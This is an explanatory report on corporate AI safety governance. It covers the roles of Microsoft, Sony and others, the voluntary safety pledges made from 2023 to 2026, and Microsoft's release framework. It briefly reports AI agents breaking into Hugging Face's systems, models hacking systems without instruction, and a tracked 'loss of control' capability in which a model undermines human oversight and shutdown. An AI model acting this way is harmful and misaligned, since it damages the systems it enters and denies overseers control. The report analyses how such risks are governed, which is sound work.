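# Corporate AI safety commitments and the part played by companies such as Microsoft and Sony

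## Which companies take part in AI safety governance, and in what roles?

AI safety governance consists of the rules, and the checks on those rules, that governments, companies and other organisations use to try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Laws and regulators provide part of it, and companies provide much of the rest. Companies make promises to governments, write their own procedures for testing and releasing models, agree on common practices with competitors, and try to influence legislation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play a large part because they train the most capable models. Microsoft sells computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic, owns shares in both, and trains its own models. Nvidia makes the processors used for much of this work. Electronics companies such as Sony and Samsung are less directly involved with the models, but they put AI into consumer products,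 and Sony also owns music, films and games that AI companies want to use as training data.

### Basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were frontier models in the autumn of 2026. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is. A very large set of numbers, called the model weights, determines how such a model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor its use, so the terms on which a company shares them matter for safety as well as business. When Microsoft began to license the weights of some of its models in November 2026, it let customers retrain them on confidential data within a closed environment in Azure, its cloud service, according to РБК-Україна's *Microsoft кидає виклик GPT і Claude*.

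A severe risk is a risk to national security or to public safety on a large scale. The usual example is a model that helps an untrained person make a biological weapon. A safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its most capable models for such risks and for deciding whether to release them. Frameworks generally rely on capability thresholds, which describe the levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards. One threshold might be the ability to guide someone with basic training in biology through every step of producing a known pathogen.

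The added safeguards, called mitigations, can include training the model to refuse certain requests, restricting who may use it, or guarding its weights more closely. In November 2026, Microsoft restricted access to a model that finds software vulnerabilities, offering it at first only to a small group of customers, as reported in The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing*. Such a model can help intruders exploit flaws as well as help engineers repair them.

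Third-party evaluation is testing by people outside the company that built the model, such as a government institute that examines it before release. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to a more intrusive form, in which independent evaluators have permanent, employee-level access. This was a voluntary commitment, meaning a public promise that the company had no legal obligation to make. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that laboratories had discussed such evaluators for years and that basic questions remained open, including who would count as neutral and what the evaluators would do.

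### What each role lets a company control

A model developer has the most direct control. It chooses the training data, decides which tests to run, and can stop training or withhold a release. If it delays a model out of caution, it immediately loses revenue while competitors sell theirs.

A cloud host runs other companies' models in its data centres and sells access to them. It can decline to offer a model, cut off a customer who misuses one, and monitor traffic for signs of abuse. It has less influence over a developer that can use other hosts. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all offer Anthropic's Claude models, and OpenAI is now allowed to sell its products through any cloud. If one host refused a model on safety grounds, the developer could sell it through another, and the first host would lose the fees.

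Investors can influence a developer through votes, board seats or contract terms, but owning shares guarantees none of these. According to Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, filings made before Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 showed that Google would hold 13.7% of the company after the listing and Amazon 14.7%. Google's shares carry no votes. finanzen.at's *Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft, and Micron Are All Buying Anthropic’s IPO* (2026) reports that the shares Microsoft and Nvidia bought in a private sale alongside the listing also carry none. Such shareholders gain or lose money with the developer's value, whatever they think of its safety decisions.

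A deployer uses AI models or sells products built on them, whether or not it trained them. It chooses the model, decides what staff or customers may use it for, and controls which data and tools the model can access. It has to rely on the developer for the model's underlying abilities and for most tests of severe risk, but customers complain to the deployer if the product fails.

Chip suppliers choose their buyers, within the limits of export law, and can build controls into the hardware. They normally see little of what a buyer computes. Rules that slow data centre construction would reduce their sales. Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* reports that demand for AI chips drove an operating profit of $80.5 billion at Samsung.

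Owners of training material, such as record companies and film studios, can license their works to developers, refuse to license them, or sue over unauthorised use. These choices affect what models are trained on and how much developers pay for it, but they give the owners hardly any influence over whether a finished model is dangerous. The owners could lose licence income, and perhaps part of their market if models produce substitutes for their works.

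The table shows which of these roles seven companies play. A dash means the role is absent or minor.

| Company | Model developer | Cloud host | Investor in other developers | Deployer | Chip supplier | Owner of training material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | MAI models; a general-purpose frontier model in preparation | OpenAI, Anthropic and open-source models | About 24% of OpenAI; shares in Anthropic | Copilot, Microsoft 365, GitHub | Maia chips for its own data centres | Games |
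| Google | Frontier models (Gemini) | Own and outside models, including Claude | About 13.7% of Anthropic | Search, Android, office software | Designs its own AI chips | – |
| OpenAI | Frontier models (GPT) | – | – | ChatGPT | – | – |
| Anthropic | Frontier models (Claude) | – | – | Claude applications, including office tools | – | – |
| Nvidia | Openly released models | – | Shares in Anthropic | – | AI processors | – |
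| Samsung | Smaller models for its own products | – | – | Phones and appliances | Memory chips | – |
| Sony | No frontier model established | – | – | Internal AI platform; consumer products | Mainly image sensors | Music, films, games |

### Microsoft as host, investor and developer

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, then a small research laboratory, in 2019, with $1 billion. Its total investment had reached $13 billion by April 2026, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft (2025) put its holding at roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reports that the share fell to 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September, and that Microsoft has not explained why.

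Besides holding a stake in OpenAI, Microsoft earned $10 billion in revenue from it in the quarter to September 2026, almost 11% of Microsoft's sales. Bishop (2026) points out in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that this was more than Microsoft earned from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licences and Surface devices. The figure combines cloud fees with a share of OpenAI's own revenue, and Microsoft does not publish the split. At the end of 2025, Microsoft held $625 billion in unfulfilled cloud orders, and Directions on Microsoft attributes 45% of that, or about $280 billion, to OpenAI.

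An April 2026 agreement loosened Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and new OpenAI products go to Azure first unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will continue paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. Microsoft therefore still has a large financial interest in sales of OpenAI's technology, but less power to decide where OpenAI sells it.

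In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, its newer partner, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing on Azure. Anthropic's later stock-market filings contain a commitment of at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and June 2033, an average of nearly $7 billion a year, according to *Microsoft Aktie*, a German article for investors. Microsoft booked a paper gain of $3.2 billion on its Anthropic investment in the quarter to June 2026, according to Webrazzi's *Microsoft, Anthropic yatırımından 3,2 milyar dolarlık kazanç elde etti* (2026).

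Microsoft's stake in Anthropic is less clear than its stake in OpenAI. Technology companies bought $26 billion of shares in the private sale, and Sostav attributes $10 billion each to Google and Nvidia, so Microsoft bought at most $6 billion. The listing valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic mit Rekord-Börsengang* (2026), so $6 billion would buy less than half a percent of the company. Any shares Microsoft already held would add to that.

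The contracts also give Microsoft different interests in a slowdown at each developer. Its revenue share from OpenAI depends on OpenAI's sales, at least until the payments reach their cap. Anthropic owes its minimum payment regardless of how much computing it uses, so a few months without training would not by themselves reduce that income. Either way, Microsoft would still miss out on the growth that investors expect.

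Microsoft is meanwhile starting to compete with the companies it hosts. In August 2025 it presented its first models developed entirely in-house. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Targets Legal Fears to Sell Its Powerful New AI Model* describes seven more that followed in June 2026, including MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's first model built to reason through problems in steps. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 53% on a test of complex programming tasks, against 51.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 59.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In November 2026 Microsoft released another seven models for uses including coding, cybersecurity, images and speech, and said it was preparing a general-purpose frontier model.

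Whether this makes Microsoft a frontier developer depends on how strictly the definition is read. According to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, the company's stated aim is for MAI models to approach the capabilities of leading models within three to six months of those models' release, which would place it just behind the frontier. However, in Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), Microsoft claims that its cybersecurity model beats GPT-6 Astra on one security benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task. The Indian Express cautions that Microsoft chose its benchmarks and that discounts may explain some of the price gap. If the claim is even roughly right, a specialised model can match frontier models in a dangerous field without being one, and rules that cover only general-purpose models would miss it.

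### Sony as a deployer

Sony has a much simpler role. Its businesses are games, music, film, finance, semiconductors and electronics. *Efforts of Sony Group concerning Democratization of Generative AI* (Hirano and Oba, 2025), written by two Sony managers, describes how the group uses AI. Since August 2023, employees have had an internal chat application with access to more than 130 language and image models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. By August 2025, it had about 50,000 registered users, of whom 8,000 were active each month. More than 300 departments had begun trials of AI in their own work, and 51 of those trials had led to regular use.

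There is no evidence here that Sony trains a frontier model. Hirano and Oba mention in-house models and smaller models tuned for particular tasks, but no general-purpose system that rivals those of OpenAI or Google. Their subject is office work, so they may not cover everything Sony's researchers are doing. Still, the omission fits the rest of their account, in which Sony connects to several clouds to use the best models on the market and avoid depending on one supplier. A company in this position can decide how its staff and products use AI, but it has no frontier weights to protect or frontier release to delay, so a promise from Sony to do either would change little.

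### Four channels of participation

Companies take part in governance through pledges to governments, internal rules, industry bodies and lobbying. These channels differ mainly in who can hold the company to its commitments.

If a company breaks a pledge to a government, such as a promise to let outsiders test a model before release, the government can complain in public but usually cannot impose a fine. Companies also set internal rules, such as Microsoft's code of conduct for model development, which Suleyman published in September 2026. These rules bind employees, but the executives who approved them can change them. In industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, competitors share research and agree on common practices. However, Herrera reports that AI executives have said a joint slowdown would need government consent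 to avoid breaking US antitrust law. Companies also lobby legislators to adopt, weaken or drop legal requirements, and when they succeed, the change applies to their competitors too.

A company can use several channels and go further in one than in another. On the day he published Microsoft's code, Suleyman called on labs to disclose their models' capabilities to "responsible third parties", but declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact that other companies were discussing.

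### AI ethics and severe risk

AI ethics is one of two kinds of work that companies often call "responsible AI". It deals with fairness, privacy and transparency: whether a recruitment tool ranks women below equally qualified men, whether a chatbot reveals personal data, and whether customers know they are talking to a machine. These harms arise in ordinary use, and nearly every organization that deploys AI has to deal with them. At Sony, for instance, the security, privacy, legal and AI ethics departments jointly set the rules for the internal chat application.

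Severe risks involve events that may be rare, or may never have happened, but could injure very many people. A company cannot wait for complaints to find out whether its model can help make a biological weapon. Before release, it has to have specialists try to get the model to do so. This task falls mainly on developers because they control the model. Even people in charge of this work disagree about the scale of the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models behave as intended, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity above 10%. Suleyman called the estimate "not really a helpful frame" in his interview with Herrera.

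The two kinds of work share some tools. Access controls protect both personal data and model weights, and published test results help customers worried about bias as well as regulators worried about cyberattacks. The overlap grows when companies deploy agents, AI systems that carry out a series of actions with little supervision. Hirano and Oba list accountability for autonomous behaviour, and the balance between autonomy and safety, among the problems Sony still has to solve. An agent that fails in an office might make a wrong payment or leak a file. The same questions of permission and control became a matter of public security in July 2026, when agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

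## What have companies promised governments since 2023?

Companies began making joint public promises to governments about AI safety in July 2023, and by December 2026 they had made seven main sets. The promises did not become steadily stricter. The most demanding one, to stop work on a model whose risks the company cannot reduce enough, dates from May 2024, and neither of the two texts from late 2026 repeats it. Signatories of the White House accord of September 2026 have since made a new promise, to hire an outside auditor by a fixed date. None of the seven sets carries a penalty. Microsoft took part in at least five, while Sony is not among the original signatories or named contributors of any.

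### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed on eight commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to:

1. have people inside and outside the company try to make their models misbehave, a practice known as red-teaming;
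2. share information about dangerous capabilities, and about attempts to defeat safeguards, with governments and each other;
3. protect unreleased model weights from intruders and from their own staff;
4. encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
5. develop ways for people to recognise AI-generated sound and images, such as watermarks;
6. publish reports on the abilities, limits and suitable uses of each significant new model;
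7. prioritise research on bias, discrimination and privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with large social problems, such as disease and climate change.

Some of these commitments are fairly concrete. The third requires a company to limit access to model weights to people who need it for their jobs. The first, on red-teaming, lists subjects to test, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and a model's ability to copy itself, but no test result would block a release. A company could discover that its model gives useful help with a pathogen, describe the finding in its report, release the model anyway, and still have kept the first and sixth commitments. The eighth is so broad that it is hard to imagine a company breaking it.

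The scope is also unclear. Commitments about particular models apply only to those more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 given as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, nearly every serious model released since then is covered. If the frontier moves as new models are released, only a model more powerful than everything already on the market is covered, and these clauses might never apply to a company that stays a few months behind the leaders. Microsoft, which aims to follow just behind the leaders, would be in that position for the models it trains itself.

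The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so both sides treated them as temporary.

### The two pledges made in Seoul

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed at first: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, which brought the total to twenty.

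Each signatory had to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The Seoul text sets out what the framework must contain. The company assesses its frontier models for severe risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It defines thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explains how it chose them, and gives specific examples of situations that would cross them. It describes its safeguards for keeping risks below the thresholds and the steps it will take if a model reaches one. If no safeguard would be enough, it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

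The company must also assign people and money to this work and publish information about how it is doing so. It may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to an unjustified degree, but it should share them with trusted bodies such as its home government. The signatories separately affirmed a list of "current best practices" that is almost the same, item for item, as the White House list of 2023, so what had been the whole promise ten months earlier was now the minimum.

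Samsung, an electronics company, signed a pledge about frontier models even though it was not a leading developer of them. Most of the duties would apply to Samsung only if it trained or deployed such a model.

The Seoul AI Business Pledge is a separate document from the same week, and press accounts sometimes confuse the two. Fourteen companies, including Samsung, Naver, Google and Microsoft, pledged to develop AI responsibly, pursue sustainable innovation and spread AI's benefits fairly. The pledge contains no thresholds and does not require a framework.

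### Reports to the OECD and the New Delhi commitments

In October 2023 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, agreed on eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, known together as the Hiroshima process. The code repeats much of the White House list, including testing and watermarks. Its eleventh action goes further, encouraging developers to protect personal data and intellectual property, including copyrighted works. That clause matters more to Sony, which owns music and films, than anything in the Seoul text.

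The code provided no way to show whether anyone followed it. So in February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, opened a reporting framework. Companies fill in a questionnaire whose seven parts cover how they identify risks, how they manage them and secure their systems, what they publish about their models, how they govern themselves and handle incidents, how they mark AI-generated content, what safety research they fund, and how their work serves wider human interests. The OECD publishes the answers online and expects companies to update them.

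About twenty organisations reported in the first round, in April 2025. They included Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and a sizeable Japanese group with Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank. Companies are required only to answer the questions, so one that honestly reported doing no external testing would meet the requirement. The OECD does not audit the reports. They are useful mainly because their common format lets readers compare companies' answers to the same question, which is difficult when each company designs its own document.

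The company pledge from the February 2026 AI summit in India moved away from severe risk. In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, frontier developers and Indian companies such as Sarvam promised to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs and skills. They also promised to improve the testing of models in more languages and local settings, which has some bearing on safety because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. Neither promise sets a threshold or creates a reason to withhold a model.

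### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page text. The company signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The press has called the text both the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Its full title, as given in Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, joins the two names with a colon.

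Each company committed itself to four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team with the authority to check that those controls work and to see that the company fixes any problems;
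3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the whole process and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The clause on hacking follows the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents that Anthropic had disclosed. No earlier pledge dealt so directly with a model that attacks someone without being told to.

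The structure resembles financial auditing, in which a company keeps accounts, an internal department checks them, an outside firm reviews them and a board committee hears the results. But financial auditors work to accounting standards that the company did not write, and AI has no equivalent yet. The accord names no government-appointed common auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and leaves the companies to develop standards together in regular meetings. The independence of the fourth layer also depends on who controls the board. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so he can replace the directors who sit on the committee.

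The White House added deadlines on 3 December, when members of its AI task force met the signatories. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies made a weaker promise about the board committee, saying they "will aim" to have it meet by that date to review compliance with the accord.

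The companies can meet all these dates without making any model safer. The dates are still useful, because an outsider can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor. But as Business Standard describes the accord, the auditor's findings go to the board committee, with no duty to publish them. The accord therefore requires less disclosure than the 2023 commitments, in which companies promised public reports on their models.

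Microsoft did not sign, although its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting. The heads of several other companies that did not sign, including AMD, also attended. The White House named the same six companies in its account of the December meeting, with SpaceX in place of xAI, so there is no sign that Microsoft had joined by then. Microsoft's position slightly behind the frontier does not explain its absence, since Nvidia, mainly a chip supplier, did sign. The promises cover the OpenAI and Anthropic models that Microsoft hosts, because their developers signed, but not Microsoft's own MAI models, including the cybersecurity model it released in November.

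### The Dumfries House Principles

The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that runs private discussions on international affairs, published the most recent text, a set of ten principles, on 4 December 2026. King Charles had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland, that September, and the foundation then drafted the principles in confidential talks with the participants.

ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026) lists all ten. Four concern power and danger:

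- Prudence at the frontier is common sense, so capabilities that could cause grave or irreversible harm must undergo rigorous testing.
- Individuals, companies and states that hold power over AI must answer for it.
- Humans must remain responsible for the gravest decisions, such as whether to kill, to convict, or to deny someone medical care or freedom.
- AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, without manipulation or deception.

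The other six describe AI as an engine of human progress and extend the principles to the physical world. They also call for AI that serves people and the environment, a fair division of benefits and burdens, fulfilling work, and wider access to education.

The principle on grave decisions is the most specific. Read strictly, it would rule out software that denies a patient treatment without a human making the decision, whichever company supplied the model. The other principles are hard to apply to a particular case. For example, "rigorous" testing could mean a week of internal trials or months of access for a government laboratory.

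Some reports say that Microsoft and other companies agreed to the principles, which overstates what is known. According to Ditchley, as reported in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026), the people who worked on the text included staff of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. The document has no list of signatories, according to *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology news site. Microsoft is therefore best described as a contributor rather than a signatory. Ditchley did not name Sony, but it said only that the contributors "included" staff of the six companies, which does not rule out Sony's involvement.

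The principles are meant to frame values and limits against which people can judge their choices, according to the launch statement carried in Gibson (2026), *AI leaders get behind AI principles*. Ditchley did not intend them as regulation. In the same article, John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said engineers still had to put them into practice, beginning with clarity about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life. The principles may also influence diplomacy. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in January 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI that November, according to the Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*.

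### The pledges compared

The table applies five tests to each pledge. "Nothing specified" means the text sets no consequence. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can still act against deceptive statements to consumers, for example if a company advertises a safety test it never ran. Such a case is easier to bring over a precise claim than a general aspiration.

| Pledge | Who signed | How specific is the duty? | Is there a date? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
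|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 7 companies, later 16; Microsoft among the first | Lists subjects for testing and reporting; no result blocks release | No; lasts until equivalent regulation | Red-teamers the company chooses; readers of its reports | Nothing specified |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, 2024 | 16 companies, later 20; Microsoft and Samsung among the first | Thresholds, safeguards and a pause clause; the company sets the levels | Framework due by February 2025 | The company; outside evaluators and governments "as appropriate" | Nothing specified |
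| Seoul AI Business Pledge, 2024 | 14 companies, including Microsoft and Samsung | General aims | No | Nobody | Nothing specified |
| Hiroshima reporting framework, 2025 | About 20 organisations in the first round, including Microsoft | Fixed questions; no required standard of safety | First reports in April 2025, then updates | Readers; the OECD does not audit | Nothing specified |
| New Delhi commitments, 2026 | Frontier developers and Indian companies | Two areas of work; no measurable target | No | Nobody | Nothing specified |
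| White House accord, 2026 | 6 companies; not Microsoft | Four layers of control; no required standard of safety | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | An auditor the company hires; a committee of its board | Nothing specified |
| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | No signatories; Microsoft contributed | Values, with a few firm limits on automated decisions | No | Nobody | Nothing specified |

### How the Seoul pause clause would work

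The strongest clause in any of these texts is the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot sufficiently mitigate, but it leaves much to the company's judgment. Suppose a developer has set a threshold for help with producing a known pathogen, and its testers find that a new model crosses it. The developer trains the model to refuse, adds a filter that blocks suspicious requests, and asks outside specialists to try again. The specialists get past the safeguards in two attempts out of a hundred. The company then decides whether that counts as sufficient mitigation.

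The developer may now release the model if two in a hundred is below the threshold, but the Seoul text doesn't give a number for the threshold. The developer wrote the threshold, chose the test and decides what the result means. If it concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable, it can release the model and truthfully say that it followed its own rules. The clause takes effect only if the developer decides that no safeguard will be enough.

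Twenty companies have made the promise, including developers in China and the United Arab Emirates, so it reaches more widely than any single country's law. Some important competitors have not signed, including DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose open models rival those of the signatories. DeepSeek could therefore release a model comparable to one that a signatory was withholding.

The duty is more precise than in the other pledges because a company has to give examples of intolerable situations and set thresholds that can be used to assess whether a model has crossed them. The promise applied from May 2024, but the framework containing the thresholds was not due until February 2025, so a company's models could not be assessed against its thresholds until it had set them.

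Outsiders can check only part of the clause. They can see when a model is released and compare the published test results with the framework. Development is much harder to observe. If a company keeps training a model that has crossed a threshold, or lets its own engineers use it, people outside may not know that the model exists. The outside auditor required by the 2026 accord could check some of this, but the accord contains no promise to stop, so the auditor would have no such promise to verify. The accord's board committee must make sure that the company fixes any problems. The Dumfries House principle on prudence likewise requires testing but states no consequence if a model fails.

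A company can also avoid a breach by changing the threshold. Under the Seoul text, signatories may change their methods as the science evolves, provided they explain the changes publicly. This is reasonable when a test measures the wrong thing, but it would also let a company raise its threshold just before a model reached it. The clause is therefore mainly a duty to explain. Having to give reasons in front of customers, employees and journalists puts some pressure on a company, but much less than an obligation to stop would.

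### Why governments chose pledges

Pledges were quicker to obtain than laws, and a government that wanted something in place in 2023 had few other options. The Biden administration called the heads of leading AI companies to the White House on 4 May 2023 and had a finished text eleven weeks later. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, but the law did not enter into force until August 2024. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* noted that the EU was still passing the act when governments met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 for the first AI safety summit. The G7 had just agreed its voluntary code.

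It was also unclear what a law should require. The 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration accepted that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but also that its risks and capabilities were "not fully understood", according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). A test for dangerous capabilities written into law in 2023 might have been useless a year later. Under a pledge, the companies could write the tests and revise them as they learned more, but that freedom also weakens the pause clause.

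Pledges were also easier to extend across countries than laws. Zhipu in Beijing, G42 in Abu Dhabi and OpenAI in San Francisco all agreed to the same text in Seoul, although no single legislature has authority over all three.

In October 2023 President Biden also signed an executive order that legally required AI companies to report the risks of their technology, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. The voluntary commitments of July 2023 were written to last until regulation replaced them, and they outlasted the order, though by then no official was responsible for following them up.

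By September 2026, speed and uncertainty were weaker explanations for relying on voluntary commitments, because the US government had had three years to legislate and to study the technology. Its choice of a voluntary accord was largely political. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law, and Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the signatories committed to the controls whether or not that happens.

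### Did companies promise only what they already did?

The leading AI companies have often promised governments things they were already doing. A promise like that earns a company credit without changing its behaviour. Months before OpenAI made its White House commitments, which included red-teaming, it had brought in outside experts to red-team GPT-4 and published a report on the results. It had also begun paying outsiders who found security flaws. Microsoft and Adobe had been developing a standard for labelling the origin of images since 2021. Anthropic and OpenAI both had safety frameworks by the end of 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own four days before the Seoul commitments. When Anthropic agreed to an external auditor in September 2026, it had already promised outside evaluators closer access than the accord requires.

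The main reply is that the leaders were not the only signatories. Most of the companies that signed in Seoul in May 2024 had not published a safety framework by then. The pledge gave them a model to follow and a deadline, and Microsoft was among those that published their first framework in time for the Paris summit. How many others did so, and how well the companies have followed their frameworks since, are questions of compliance. A second reply, which applies to the leaders too, is that a company can less easily drop a practice quietly once it has promised to keep it, because employees and reporters can point to the broken promise.

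These replies work best for pledges that require something an outsider can look for. The Seoul commitments required companies to publish a document by a certain month, and the accord now requires an auditor by 31 December. The replies are much weaker for the Seoul AI Business Pledge and most of the Dumfries House Principles, because a company could change nothing and nobody could show that it had broken its word.

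## How does Microsoft decide whether an AI model is safe to release?

Microsoft screens its most advanced models with general tests of ability, examines the strongest ones for specific dangers, and rates each danger low, medium, high or critical. It may release a model if the ratings are low or medium. If a rating is high or critical, Microsoft has to add safeguards until a second assessment gives a lower rating, and senior executives then decide whether to release the model. These rules come from Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company promised in Seoul, first published in February 2025 and revised in February 2026. The order of the steps is clear, but some thresholds are vague or missing, and the rules apply mainly to models that Microsoft trains itself.

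### What Microsoft looks for

The 2026 version covers five "tracked high-risk capabilities":

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- help with highly disruptive or destructive cyberattacks;
- advanced autonomy, the ability to complete expert-level tasks alone, including AI research;
- loss of control, a model's ability to undermine human oversight until people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut it down;
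- harmful manipulation, the ability to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

For each capability, Microsoft and outside experts identify who might use it to cause harm, how they would do it, and which technical obstacle would be most likely to stop them. For example, a group planning a biological attack might find plenty of published information but lack the laboratory skill to use it. Testers would then focus on whether the model can make up for that missing skill. If it clearly cannot, they can rule out the scenario early and spend their time on others.

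### Which models Microsoft screens

The screening stage, called a leading indicator assessment, uses benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) for six general abilities: general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, work with very long documents, spatial understanding, planning and tool use, and advanced software engineering. None of these is dangerous in itself, but Microsoft assumes that a model able to give serious help with a weapon will also do well on these benchmarks. It considers them the most useful early sign available now and intends to replace them with direct tests of dangerous abilities as those tests improve.

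Microsoft runs the screening during pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from text, and again when that phase ends. It repeats the tests after post-training, which teaches the model to reason and follow instructions, and once more before deployment. After that, it screens the model at least every six months, because new tools and further training can make the model more capable.

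A benchmark qualifies only if the best models "typically score lower than 70%". This rule is sound because a test that every strong model passes cannot show which one is stronger. But it also means that benchmarks soon stop qualifying. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on a medium-sized reasoning model, gives the model's score on a 2025 mathematics competition as 97%, so the competition could no longer count. Microsoft has to keep replacing its tests, which makes results hard to compare from year to year. A model that looks unremarkable on a new, harder benchmark may be more capable than one that caused concern on an easier benchmark a year earlier.

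Microsoft also does not make clear what result sends a model on to the next stage. Any model "demonstrating frontier capabilities" gets a deeper assessment, but the 2026 version does not define the phrase. The original version, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), defined it as making a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one general ability or exceeding it in most of them. A company just behind the leaders might never build a model that met this definition, a weakness shared by the White House commitments of 2023. But because Microsoft removed the definition without replacing it, outsiders cannot check whether the company should have looked more closely at a particular model.

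Microsoft now chooses which models to screen based largely on legal requirements. It screens any model covered by the frontier provisions of the EU's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act or New York's RAISE Act. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The threshold in the California and New York laws is 10²⁶.

MAI-Thinking-1 may fall below both lines. According to Microsoft AI, the model uses 34.7 billion parameters for each token, a word or piece of a word, and trained on 33.55 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning, a later phase in which it practised tasks and received rewards. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token:

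6 × (34.7 × 10⁹) × (33.55 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.0 × 10²⁴

Reinforcement learning would have had to add about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations for the total to reach the European legal threshold. If it added less, that threshold alone did not require Microsoft to screen the model. Microsoft may have screened it anyway, because the framework also refers more loosely to assessing the company's "most advanced models".

### The fine-tuning rule

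Microsoft screens a model that it has fine-tuned, or trained further, if the fine-tuning used more than one third of the computing that went into the base model. This applies whether Microsoft or another company built the base model. If the base model took 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁴, so Microsoft would screen a model fine-tuned with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations but not one fine-tuned with 1.5 × 10²⁴.

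Many developers do not publish how much computing they used. For third-party models of unknown size, Microsoft therefore assumes a base of 10²⁵ operations:

10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

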